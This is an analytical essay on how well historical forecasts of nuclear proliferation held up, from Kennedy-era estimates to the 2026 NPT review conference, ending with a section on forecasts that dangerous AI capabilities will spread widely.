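| West Germany | Moderate | 0.30 | No |
| Sweden | Unclear | 0.20 | No |
| India | Low, but depends on China | 0.10 | No |
| Italy | Low | 0.10 | No |
| Japan | Very low, but depends on China | 0.05 | No |
| Canada | Very low | 0.02 | No |
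| Total | | 2.32 | 2 |

Adding the 2.3 expected newcomers to the four existing nuclear powers gives about six, the actual number in 1973. Counting all of the same eight countries as newcomers because they were able to build weapons would give twelve.

These probabilities were chosen with hindsight, so the close match proves little. India's 0.10 owes the most to hindsight, since India exploded its device the year after the period ended, and in October 1964 the agencies put the chance that India would decide to build weapons at better than even. But the result does not depend much on the exact figures. Doubling the six lowest probabilities raises the expected total by 0.77, to about seven. To expect ten nuclear powers, one would have to treat China and Israel as certain and give the other six an average chance of two in three. McNamara rated the motivation of four of those six as low or very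 low.

Adding the probabilities gives the correct expected number of nuclear states even if the countries' decisions affect one another, provided that each probability allows for what the other countries might do. If the figures for India and Japan assumed that China had no bomb, they would be too low, and so would the total. McNamara noted that both countries' decisions depended on China. Since a Chinese bomb was nearly certain, a sensible forecaster would have taken it into account when estimating their chances.

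Links between countries' decisions affect the chance of an extreme outcome much more than they affect the average. If all eight decisions were independent, the probabilities in the table would imply about a 0.1 per cent chance of ten or more nuclear powers. But suppose there were a 10 per cent chance of a crisis, perhaps a collapse of trust in American protection, that would lead West Germany, Sweden, India and Italy all to build bombs. If their chances outside the crisis were lowered to keep each country's overall probability the same as in the table, the average would still be 6.3, but the chance of ten or more nuclear powers would rise to about 6 per cent.

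### A warning about the worst case

A defender of Kennedy can cite that last figure. A president has to consider unlikely outcomes, and Kennedy called his highest range a possibility and attached a condition to his other numbers. If there was one chance in twenty of a world with ten or more nuclear powers, he had good reason to be haunted by it, and the fact that there were never more than seven in the 1970s does not prove him wrong.

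This is a fair defence of the figure of twenty-five. It is weaker for Kennedy's figures of ten nuclear states by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He said this might happen if the test-ban talks failed, and most listeners would have thought he expected it in that case. The defence does not cover the October 1960 debate, where he gave a date and no condition, or the eight events that the agencies treated as certain in 1957–58 and that never happened.

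A warning without a probability is also hard to act on. A government should do something about a 5 per cent chance of twenty nuclear powers, but it should do much more about a 50 per cent chance, and Kennedy's words are compatible with both. Listeners tend to supply their own probability. Schneider describes how two groups of American officials wrote that India's 1974 nuclear explosion "could" set off a chain reaction. Within weeks Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, was calling further proliferation "probably inevitable".

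## Did the warnings prevent the spread they predicted?

A self-defeating forecast causes action that stops it from coming true. If Kennedy's warning frightened governments into preventing a world of twenty nuclear powers, the small number that emerged does not show that he was wrong.

Defenders of the 1960s warnings can point to several steps governments took after hearing them. Governments signed the partial test ban in August 1963. The Gilpatric committee proposed a far larger nonproliferation programme in January 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. Throughout the decade, the United States pressed its allies not to build nuclear weapons. Lavoy writes that nonproliferation became a top priority under Johnson and that proliferation slowed considerably as a result.

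The defence that a warning prevented what it predicted would excuse almost any failed warning, since somebody usually does something after hearing one. A forecast contributed to restraint only if it reached people with the power to act, they acted because of it and not for reasons they already had, and their action changed some government's choice about the bomb. The last condition is the hardest to establish because it depends on what that government would have done otherwise.

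### Policies older than the warnings

The forecasts reached presidents, since McNamara wrote for Kennedy and the Gilpatric committee wrote for Johnson. But most of the nonproliferation policies were older than the best-known warnings.

Kennedy had called for a test ban since 1956, and he was already considering a treaty against proliferation before his news conference of March 1963. On 28 November 1962, his national security adviser told Dean Rusk that the president had approved Rusk's plan to discuss such a treaty with Moscow (Bundy, 1962, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*). Under Rusk's draft, the nuclear powers would promise not to give other states national control of nuclear weapons or help them make any. The other signatories would promise not to make or acquire them. The NPT was later based on much the same promises. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the draft, partly because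 it did not provide for inspection. The West German foreign minister said that his country could accept such an agreement if China did.

Kennedy's public warning therefore started neither policy, though it may have won support for both. The secret forecasts are more likely to have helped start them. In 1958, when the intelligence agencies were still predicting too many nuclear states, they wrote that a Soviet-American agreement to ban or limit tests would restrain other countries, but that the effect would soon fade without further disarmament. *The Impact of Nuclear Posture on Non-Proliferation*, a paper by the advocacy group Ploughshares, quotes this passage as evidence that fear of proliferation shaped American arms control. Kennedy also wanted to reduce radioactive fallout and slow the arms race with Moscow.

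American officials disagreed about how much the test ban would hinder a country starting a nuclear weapons programme. McNamara told the Senate in 1963 that testing underground would sharply raise the cost of a programme. In April 1964 the government's atomic intelligence committee judged that the added cost was unlikely to deter anyone, and that October the intelligence agencies wrote that the treaty posed no significant technical problem for a small programme. If the ban held any country back, it was probably for political reasons.

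Kennedy's officials also promoted the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force under shared control, to reduce European interest in national ones. The Eisenhower administration had proposed it in December 1960 (Lanoszka 2018, *American Security Guarantees during the Cold War, 1949–1980*). Some of Kennedy's officials wanted to attack China's nuclear plants, jointly with the Soviet Union if possible. The Soviets rejected the idea, the United States chose diplomacy, and China tested its bomb in October 1964.

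### The Gilpatric report

The ten members of Gilpatric's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation had differing opinions at first but reached unanimous conclusions. They told Johnson that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". They wrote that unless the United States acted soon, more and more countries would start weapons programmes, "possibly beginning within a matter of months". They acknowledged that even a major effort might fail, but thought that partial success would justify the effort.

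The committee wanted a broad international treaty because it doubted that pressure on individual countries would work without one. It named seven countries that might need "strong pressure" to join: West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden. It also wanted the government to prepare economic restrictions severe enough to reverse a decision to build a bomb.

Its plans for individual countries mixed rewards with threats. In return for India's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the United States could offer to act if another country attacked India with them. It would also back a larger Indian role in the United Nations and support scientific projects that brought India prestige, but it would reconsider its aid if India built a bomb. The United States would renew its commitment to defend Japan. Israel would keep American assurances against being overrun by Egypt only as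 long as it had no nuclear weapons.

The members disagreed about West Germany. Several thought that something like the Multilateral Force might be essential. Others thought it would be enough to give Bonn a larger part in NATO's nuclear planning, and that Washington could also make clear that American troops would leave if West Germany got its own bomb. A third group wanted to emphasize German reunification more, since a German bomb would have made it harder.

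The committee's main international proposals had mixed results.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A treaty against spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons | The NPT, concluded in 1968 and in force from 1970 |
| A ban on all nuclear tests | A treaty in 1996, which has not entered into force |
| Nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa | Treaties now in effect in both regions |
| A NATO nuclear force or a substitute for it | Washington dropped the force; NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group |
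| A Soviet-American agreement to stop making fissile material for weapons | None in the 1960s |
| A freeze on missiles and bombers, with cuts of perhaps 30 per cent | None in the 1960s |

The White House never formally issued the presidential order the committee had drafted to carry out its programme. Johnson also restricted the report to a small circle of senior officials, so it could not have prevented the spread by alarming the public.

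The NPT is the strongest evidence of the committee's influence, but the idea was not new. Rusk's 1962 draft already contained the central bargain, and the committee cited a 1961 United Nations resolution as a basis for further steps. Its more distinctive advice was to negotiate a treaty without waiting for the allies to settle the question of a NATO nuclear force.

That advice dealt with a real obstacle, because Moscow objected to the proposed force. Hughes (1965), the State Department's intelligence chief, wrote in *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement* that a joint Soviet-American treaty virtually presupposed that Washington would abandon the force. He considered a joint treaty unlikely, but the two governments agreed on one three years later. Lanoszka shows, however, that the United States gave up the force largely because Britain and France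 would not support it, so the committee deserves only part of the credit for removing the obstacle.

Two of the committee's seven countries, Israel and India, went on to build nuclear weapons. Their governments had the strongest reasons to continue, and American measures, so far as Washington applied them, did not stop either one.

### West Germany

The argument that the warnings prevented the spread they predicted is most plausible for West Germany. McNamara rated its motivation to build a bomb as moderate, higher than that of any other country on his short timetable that never built one.

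West Germany had also tried to acquire a nuclear weapon. Its 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons covered only production on its own territory, and by December 1957 it had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop them. Lanoszka traces the decision to fear of American withdrawal. In July 1956 the New York Times reported, without confirmation, that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted to cut the American army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to Washington that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the three-country project in June 1958, when he returned to power in France.

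No American warning ended that attempt, and West Germany did not make another. The episode also makes some of the agencies' early forecasts look more accurate. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* counts as errors their 1950s predictions that West Germany would seek its own weapons or a joint European force, but West Germany was taking part in a joint European weapons project at the time. The number of false positives the agencies produced in 1957–58 depends partly on how one classifies that project.

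Gerzhoy (2015) makes the case for American pressure in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West German policy from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that a threatened ally will want its own bomb as insurance because it can never fully trust a security guarantee, a nuclear power's promise to defend it. The protector therefore has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally builds a bomb, and promise to keep it if the ally complies. Such threats work best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces. Many scholars hold instead that a security guarantee removes an ally's need for its own bomb.

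Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this convincing for West Germany. He cites Gerzhoy's count, in which twelve of twenty-seven American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. West Germany was one of them, even though it hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and its own soldiers were trained and equipped to use American nuclear weapons. This suggests that reassurance alone was not enough.

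Miller mainly questions what else an ally needs besides troops and consultation. West Germany again showed interest in nuclear weapons when Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, so this change may have increased the danger that Washington was trying to reduce. Miller also suggests that West Germany might not at first have expected harsh treatment, because the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s.

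Even if Gerzhoy is right that American action changed West Germany's choice, the forecasts may not have caused that action. His account begins three years before the first intelligence estimate on proliferation, and American leaders had older reasons to fear a German bomb. Charles Bohlen, one of Kennedy's advisers, recalled that Kennedy worried about a revival of German militarism. In December 1964 Johnson told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that a 17-year-old in Germany could be a "little Hitler" in three years. These fears were reason enough to oppose a West German bomb, even without a forecast of fifteen nuclear powers.

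Lanoszka also disputes that American coercion was decisive. The United States needed its troops in West Germany to deter the Soviet Union, so it could not easily threaten to withdraw them. It also wanted to cut the cost of keeping them there, which made its promises to stay less convincing. West Germany was growing rich enough to withstand economic sanctions. He argues that alliance pressure had at most an indirect influence, and that West Germany renounced nuclear weapons when doing so served its other interests.

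The timing of West Germany's signature supports him. Johnson discussed the NPT at length with Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger in April 1967, but Kiesinger never approved it, according to the National Security Archive. The finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, led the opposition because he feared the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in". The final decision came only with the election of September 1969, according to Payne (2026) in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*. Willy Brandt, who supported the treaty, became chancellor after the election, and his government signed in November. Brandt also wanted better relations with the communist states to the east. AICGS's *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020), a history of West Germany's role in NATO's nuclear policy, describes joining the treaty as a step towards that goal.

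But refusing to sign a treaty did not necessarily mean that a country wanted a bomb. In July 1965 Hughes reported that the West German government had repeatedly promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and that a sizeable majority of the public supported this. The government objected to a formal treaty because it feared that an East German signature would bring that state some international recognition, and because it wanted to save its own signature as a bargaining counter in talks on reunification. Hughes predicted that Bonn would resist but would probably sign once many other countries had.

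In his account, the treaty played a modest part in West German restraint. It made a later change of mind harder, but it did not stop a weapons programme, because none was under way. NATO gave Bonn another reason to go without nuclear weapons. In *The Persistent Legacy*, Lutsch (2015) describes how the allies managed West Germany's wish for influence by giving it some say in NATO's nuclear planning but no control over the weapons.

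American analysts correctly predicted that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons, but they gave little weight to American pressure. In 1960 and 1961 they expected doubts about American protection to make West Germany consider a bomb, and fear of the Soviet reaction and opposition at home to hold it back. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* reports that they did not mention American opposition and added the reaction of West Germany's allies only from 1963. If Gerzhoy is right, American pressure was one of the main causes of West German restraint, and the analysts missed it.

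### Sweden

Sweden was neutral, so Washington could not threaten to abandon an alliance with it. Any American influence had to come mainly through the international climate, as the agencies expected in 1961. They thought Sweden would be technically able to build a bomb by 1963, but was unlikely to start a weapons programme if the world was calm then, especially if the major powers had agreed on steps towards disarmament. Otherwise the pressure to start one would "probably grow sharply", particularly if other countries had already decided to build the bomb.

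The test ban treaty was signed in August 1963, and Sweden did not build a bomb. This seems to support the argument that the warnings were self-defeating, because fear of proliferation had helped produce the treaty, and the analysts had thought such a step would restrain Sweden.

The rest of the forecast fits less well. China tested a bomb in October 1964 and France was still building its nuclear force, so other countries had decided to go ahead. By the analysts' reasoning, this should have increased the pressure on Sweden to do the same. But that month, as public opposition grew in Sweden, they judged a Swedish bomb unlikely.

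Swedish restraint also began before the treaty, since the agencies already thought a Swedish weapons programme unlikely in September 1960. Even so, Sweden was more seriously interested in a bomb than Switzerland, the other armed neutral in western Europe. Hughes knew of no Swiss research like the Swedish military's, and Switzerland had no uranium and faced no threat from a nearby nuclear-armed state.

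In July 1965 Hughes described a government that was keeping open the option of building a bomb in case its defence came to require one. It had not built one partly because it expected the United States and the Soviet Union to make some progress on disarmament, and at least as much because of domestic politics. The test ban may have strengthened the expectation of progress on disarmament.

Sweden was less keen on a treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons because, unless it was part of a larger disarmament agreement, it would permanently weaken Sweden's defence while the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons. Hughes expected the Swedes to stall, then probably sign if many others did, because a neutral country would not want to obstruct an agreement that might reduce tension between East and West. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968. The forecasts may have encouraged Sweden's restraint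 through the test ban, but Swedish opposition to nuclear weapons would have existed anyway.

### Countries that needed no stopping

Critics of the self-defeating argument reply that many countries on the 1963 lists did not much want a bomb in the first place. Canada had chosen not to build one before Kennedy gave his warning. Hughes wrote that Italy had shown no interest in independent control of nuclear weapons and that its government was committed to working against proliferation. He expected this to last as long as the Italian left remained a major political force and the country needed its money for economic development.

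Ploughshares lists six countries that abandoned a nuclear weapons programme, or the idea of one, before the NPT entered into force in 1970: Egypt, Italy, Japan, Norway, Sweden and West Germany. It lists sixteen that have done so since, and treats the difference as evidence that the treaty helped.

The comparison gives little support to either side. The later sixteen include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons, and Canada, which had no weapons programme in 1963. The earlier six show that countries could abstain without a treaty in force, but the warnings may still have had an effect, because by 1970 American officials had been acting on their fears for more than a decade.

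The agencies' record is better evidence for the critics. The agencies made their judgements in 1960, three years before the test ban and eight before the NPT, and more than nine in ten of the testable ones proved correct. If analysts could already see that most candidates would hold back from building nuclear weapons, those treaties cannot be the main reason they did.

But many of the 1960 forecasts covered the next ten years, and American policy could have helped make them come true. A forecast that Sweden would not build a bomb would count as correct whether the Swedes never wanted one or the test ban dissuaded them. Miller's research partly answers this objection. Some of the judgements concerned what governments wanted at the time, which no later treaty could change. The analysts also mostly reasoned well about West Germany and Japan, though they gave too much weight to West Germany's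 treaty promises.

American policy could still have been important even if the critics are right, because a defence policy can prevent proliferation without being a response to a forecast. By 1960 the United States had been defending West Germany and Japan for years, and both countries had reason to fear losing its protection if they built a bomb.

### How many bombs the warnings could have prevented

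Kennedy's lower figure for 1975 was fifteen nuclear powers, but there were seven. If preventive action alone explains the difference, it must have stopped eight countries from building a bomb. Besides those seven, McNamara's table lists only West Germany, Sweden, Italy, Japan and Canada as countries he thought could test a bomb in less than ten years. Even if American policy stopped all five, three of the eight would remain unexplained, and Canada did not want a bomb in the first place.

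If U.S. policy stopped West Germany and Sweden from building a bomb, that explains two of the eight predicted nuclear states that never appeared, or three if Japan is included. Even this is generous to the warnings, because the three countries might not have built a bomb anyway, and the forecasts did not necessarily prompt everything Washington did. The other five or six must be errors in the forecast, which counted countries that could not build a bomb in time or did not want one.

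A defender of Kennedy could answer that stopping one country may stop several. If one new bomb would have set off a chain reaction, as the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation feared, American policy might have prevented far more than two or three bombs. Nobody can rule this out, but the chains that did occur were short and ran between close rivals. A nuclear West Germany's nearest communist neighbours would have been East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and Moscow did not allow them to have the bomb.

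The agencies' June 1963 estimate came close to the actual number without assuming that the test-ban talks would succeed, so there is no large gap between forecast and outcome to explain.

No one can know whether West Germany would have tried again if the United States had withdrawn its troops, or whether Sweden would have gone ahead if the test-ban talks had failed. Neither government faced that decision, so even complete archives could not show what it would have done. The effect of the NPT is also hard to judge from forecasts that end in 1975. The treaty had then been in force for only five years, and it took effect for West Germany only that year. If it kept other countries from building a bomb, it would have done so mostly after the dates Kennedy gave.

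## Did later forecasters do better, and did any expect too little?

Forecasts of many new nuclear powers returned after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. For most of the 1960s, American agencies had expected few. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from several departments, now thought the test could start a "chain reaction". It said as many as ten more states might acquire some nuclear weapons capability or set off "peaceful" explosions of their own, particularly if Washington's response was low-key.

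The US intelligence community's formal estimate that year, *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), was more careful. The analysts wrote that many countries would have the technology and money to make nuclear weapons in the 1980s, but that politics would mainly determine how many did. Their update of 18 December, *Memorandum to Holders of Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 4-1-74* (1975), covered the earliest dates at which Taiwan, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and others could technically have a device.

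A less guarded study, the CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975), appeared the same month. Its first chapter is headed "Further proliferation seems inevitable". The study argued that reactor technology was moving closer to bomb technology, and that because suppliers were competing for sales, a country that diverted material from a power programme would still find a seller. It named ten "threshold states" and said each "could conceivably" have nuclear explosives by 1985. Later writers, including Yusuf, treat this as a CIA prediction, but the study was an essay from one office and not the agency's official position.

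### What became of the ten

No outcome can disprove a forecast of what "could conceivably" happen. But the author also thought that no major power could prevent more states from acquiring nuclear explosives, so it is fair to ask how many of the ten acquired them. The middle column below draws on the 1982 intelligence estimate and the National Intelligence Council's September 1985 review, *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*.

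| Country | Position in the early to mid-1980s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Probably had devices or could assemble them quickly | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan | Probably had a workable design but too little fissile material | Tested in 1998 |
| Taiwan | Had given up the weapons option, at least for the time being | No bomb |
| South Korea | Had given up the weapons option, at least for the time being | No bomb |
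| Argentina | Developing the means to make fissile material; new civilian government less interested in explosives | No bomb |
| Brazil | As Argentina, but further from a device | No bomb |
| Libya | Wanted a weapon but lacked trained staff and willing suppliers | No bomb; gave up its programme in 2003 |
| Iran | Re-examining a civil programme halted in 1979 | No bomb; its treaty compliance in dispute in 2026 |
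| Egypt | Planning power reactors under safeguards | No bomb |
| Spain | Not among the countries of main concern | No bomb |

Of the ten countries the study listed, one probably had a device by 1985, and two have built weapons in the half-century since. The study was poor at predicting how many countries would build weapons but better at identifying which ones might, because its list included the next two to build a bomb after India. It left out Iraq and North Korea.

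Public forecasters named more countries. In 1977 the proliferation specialists Lewis Dunn and William Overholt set out five possible chains of proliferation, which Yusuf reproduces. One ran from India through Pakistan and Iran to the Arab states and Israel, and perhaps to Brazil and Argentina. Another began with Japan and ended with West Germany, Italy and Spain. The five chains include twenty-two different countries. India had already exploded a nuclear device, and Israel already had nuclear weapons. Of the other twenty, only Pakistan has built a bomb.

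The chains also left out South Africa and North Korea, two of the three countries that have built their first weapons since 1977. Neither was responding to a neighbour's new bomb, so a forecaster looking for the next link in a regional race had little reason to include them. The same year, Ashok Kapur, a Canadian scholar, listed nine widely suspected countries, including South Africa but not Pakistan.

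### The suppliers close ranks

The clearest error in the 1975 study was its prediction that commercial competition among suppliers would defeat any attempt at control. Instead, supplier governments cooperated more closely, which the National Intelligence Council attributed mainly to India's test. An earlier group, the Zangger Committee, had existed since 1971. In 1975 the main exporters began meeting in London to agree on limits for the most sensitive equipment, especially plants for separating plutonium or enriching uranium.

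France cancelled a contract to build a separation plant in Pakistan. West Germany promised to leave such technology out of future deals after American protests about its sale to Brazil. By 1985 no supplier had made a new deal of this kind for about ten years. Pakistan and Argentina had to buy what the council's analysts called "components of components" and try to build the machinery themselves, which took much more time and money. The analysts wrote that the controls had worked better than any rational observer would have expected, given earlier attempts to restrict trade in peacetime.

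Officials recognised early that restricting supply had limits. In *The Dirty Dozen*, a State Department memorandum, Gelb (1978) credited the policy with "impressive if not total success" but thought it focused too narrowly on nuclear trade. Controls could delay a determined government, but Pakistan still got the bomb eventually. The council's analysts thought delay was the main benefit, because it gave domestic opponents time to gain influence and leaders time to change their minds.

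Market conditions also helped limit proliferation. In the early 1970s, when oil prices were rising steeply, many people predicted that dozens of developing countries would have power reactors by the 1990s and could then make plutonium. Oil prices later fell, cheaper sources of power came into use, and heavy debts left countries such as Brazil short of foreign currency. By 1983, only eight developing countries had built or started building power reactors. With so few orders, exporters were under less pressure to offer sensitive technology, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint was due to policy.

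### From "when" to "if"

American intelligence missed this improvement as it happened. In July 1982 the CIA's *Nuclear Proliferation Trends Through 1987*, a formal estimate by all the agencies, described the arrangements against proliferation as "in trouble". Brokers were getting round export rules, and faith in international inspection was declining. The National Intelligence Council later described the estimate's tone as "more of when rather than *if*".

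The estimate lists the earliest possible test in each country: South Africa at any time, Pakistan in 1983, Argentina in 1984, Taiwan in 1985, Brazil and South Korea in the late 1980s, and Iraq and Libya in the 1990s. Only Pakistan has openly tested, fifteen years after its date. An "earliest possible" date is wrong only if a country tests before it, and none did. A reader who took the dates as predictions would have expected several new nuclear powers by 1990.

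The analysts correctly predicted that India and Pakistan would in all probability both end up with nuclear weapons unless India attacked first. They also doubted that China would soon require international inspection of its nuclear exports. But within three years China, Argentina and Brazil had all begun including inspection in their nuclear agreements, though on looser terms than Washington wanted.

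The 1985 review tried to explain why no country had openly acquired nuclear weapons since China in 1964, despite decades of alarm. The analysts concluded that governments in the developing world had weaker reasons to want a bomb than earlier estimates had assumed, and that most changes since the mid-1970s had weakened those reasons further. A weapons programme could provoke a neighbour to copy it or to attack, and it put alliances and foreign loans at risk. The armed forces did not always want a bomb either. A leader and a favoured scientist had once made the nuclear decisions, but in several countries many more interests now competed over the budget.

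So officials repeated the overprediction of the 1950s, most clearly between 1974 and 1982. Miller's high score for the 1974 estimate doesn't contradict this, because the score covers what governments wanted, not how many would succeed.

### Countries that arrived early or by another route

The first serious error was an underestimate. In 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely, and according to Yusuf they repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. The test came almost a year before even their earliest date, so the 1946 forecast had been more accurate.

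The agencies correctly predicted the year of China's first nuclear test, but they expected the bomb to use plutonium. In 1963 they thought China would not have highly enriched uranium ready before 1966, and more probably not until 1968 or 1969. The bomb China tested in October 1964 used enriched uranium, which was ready two to five years earlier than they had expected, so their correct date was partly luck.

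They also grew more doubtful about Israel after its leaders had made the main decisions. They more clearly misjudged South Africa's ability. In their 1966 estimate, they judged that it wanted a bomb but would need substantial outside help. Lavoy writes that South Africa began a crash programme in 1973 and produced six bombs for aircraft by 1989, and he concludes that the agencies had underestimated what it could do on its own. By 1982 they had corrected this, judging that South Africa probably had weapons or could produce them at short notice.

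A forecast about Iraq came true for reasons the forecasters did not foresee. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in June 1981. The CIA's 1982 estimate still held that Iraq meant to get a weapon eventually, and suggested that the raid might make it more secretive. But the analysts measured Iraq's progress mainly by the plutonium it could no longer make. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council went further and saw "virtually no chance" that Iraq, Iran, Libya or Egypt could reach the technical level needed for a nuclear device within ten years.

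After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which American intelligence had mostly missed. The 1985 forecast was correct about the outcome, since Iraq had no bomb in 1995. But the war and the inspections that followed, rather than the obstacles the analysts had counted on, had stopped the programme.

India's tests of May 1998 surprised nearly everyone, according to Yusuf. In 1985 American analysts had generally agreed that India would test again only if Pakistan tested first. Instead, India tested first and Pakistan followed within weeks. India had probably been able to deliver a nuclear weapon for about eight years, so the surprise was that it tested and declared itself a nuclear power. Analysts had repeatedly predicted an Indian arsenal since the 1960s without seeing one appear, which may have made later warnings easier to discount.

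### Too many bombs, in the wrong places

People who expected too many nuclear states were also surprised by the ones that emerged, and both errors can come from a single set of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten candidates a 40 per cent chance of building a bomb, and two of them do. The forecaster expected four, twice the actual number, but also thought each of those two would probably not build one, so both come as a surprise.

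Lowering every probability corrects the predicted number of nuclear states, but it makes the forecast worse for the countries that unexpectedly build weapons. The table uses made-up probabilities to compare three ways of forecasting the same ten countries. Each is graded by its Brier score, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Expected number of bombs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for every country | 4 | 0.20 |
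| 20% for every country | 2 | 0.16 |
| 80% for the two that build, 5% for the other eight | 2 | 0.01 |

Predicting the correct number of builders improves a forecast only slightly. Nearly all the remaining improvement comes from identifying which two of the ten countries were the builders, and that requires knowing something about particular governments.

Analysts often focused on the wrong source of weapons material. The National Intelligence Council found that in the estimates of 1966, 1974 and 1982, analysts worried that power reactors would supply more and more countries with plutonium. Counting power reactors added countries such as Spain and Brazil to the total of potential nuclear states. But none of the three states that have built their first weapons since 1974 got the material from a commercial power reactor. South Africa and Pakistan enriched uranium, and North Korea used a small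 reactor of its own.

Secrecy made this worse. Civil programmes are mostly open, but governments that decide to build a bomb hide the effort from people trying to track the spread of nuclear weapons, as Israel, South Africa and Iraq did.

Yusuf defends the forecasters on one point, arguing that every country that eventually built nuclear weapons had been on somebody's list of suspects and that the mistakes were about timing. This is true of the lists taken together, but it is a low standard, because over sixty years the lists grew to include most countries with a serious nuclear industry, and a government cannot prepare for all of them.

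### Forecasts that are still open

People who expected new nuclear powers in 2025 and 2026 mostly had in mind Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and one or more European states. Dunn and Overholt's proliferation chains of 1977 already included Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, West Germany, Italy and Spain, and none of the six is known to have built a bomb in the forty-nine years since.

The arguments are familiar too. Saudi Arabia is expected to follow if Iran gets a bomb. In its 1982 estimate, the CIA raised the possibility that the Saudis would become interested and turn to Pakistan for nuclear technology. For South Korea and the Europeans, the usual reason is doubt about American protection, which was already a reason to expect a West German bomb in the 1950s. Old arguments can still be right, and American protection could fail in a way it never did during the Cold War. But these forecasts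 depend on an earlier event, and nobody can judge them until it happens.

Iran is the most pressing case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If Iran has no weapon in 2035, that may be because of attacks rather than its government's restraint. In that case, as with Iraq, the outcome alone will not show which forecasters understood the country.

Iran also dominated the latest conference to review the NPT, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four drafts of a final document, but the member states agreed on none. They could not agree on a paragraph that addressed Iran's failure to comply with the treaty and said Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even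 further away* (2026) treats this as the main cause of the failure, and adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on procedure. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, and the last agreed document dates from 2010.

Viet had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility after another failure, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The 1980 conference is a reason for caution about such warnings. It too ended without a final document, which probably made the 1982 estimate gloomier. By 1985 the National Intelligence Council had concluded that the 1980 dispute was mostly about relations between rich and poor countries.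 Its analysts expected that year's conference to reaffirm the treaty, and it did.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. In 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed that they did not want more nuclear powers, and the council's analysts thought the most dangerous change would be for the two to become less able to act on that shared interest. In 2026 Russia and China sided with Iran on the procedural vote. That one vote does not show that either country wants Iran to have a bomb. But the treaty has now had three failures in a row, more than it had when analysts in 1982 thought it was in trouble.

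The past rate of proliferation is a starting point for judging new forecasts. If the pace of 1945 to 1975 had continued, eleven more nuclear powers would have appeared by the end of 2025, but only three did: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That slower rate, about one every seventeen years, implies a roughly 45 per cent chance that at least one more will appear in the next ten years. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 83 per cent.

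SIPRI's 2026 list still has nine nuclear-armed states, so any forecast of a tenth by the start of that year has failed, as far as is known. Forecasts for 2030 or 2035 can't be judged yet, and some may remain uncertain even after those dates because a state can hide its arsenal. South Africa announced that it had built nuclear weapons only after it had dismantled them.

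## Why do some people expect dangerous AI to spread to everyone?

Forecasts of rapid proliferation are now common in discussions of AI, mostly about models that could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Only a few companies build the most capable models, but some researchers, officials and companies expect the dangerous abilities of those models to reach many more people within months or a few years.

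The forecast has several versions. One is that more countries and companies will train models as good as the best. Another is that whatever the best models can do today will soon be cheap and freely available. This could happen even if the first version is false, because a country that never catches up with the leaders may still have, a year from now, everything the leaders have today. The most alarming version is that this availability will let anyone cause serious harm.

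### Who makes the forecast

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) expects more developers and argues that controlling which systems people build, and how those systems spread, "becomes less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows". Developers are mostly companies, so their number could grow even if no new country starts developing advanced AI.

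In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Kembery (2024) predicts that smaller, open and decentralised models will probably become easier to train without anyone noticing. More people could then build models somewhat below the best. He acknowledges that the timing is unclear and that progress may reach a ceiling.

Some people expect dangerous AI to spread because AI capabilities become cheap and openly available. Helen Toner makes this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but once a model has reached a given level of capability, "the cost of replicating it falls dramatically over time". Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best current models, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A government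 can track the few companies at the frontier, but it has much less hope of restricting a fixed capability, because more people can afford it each year.

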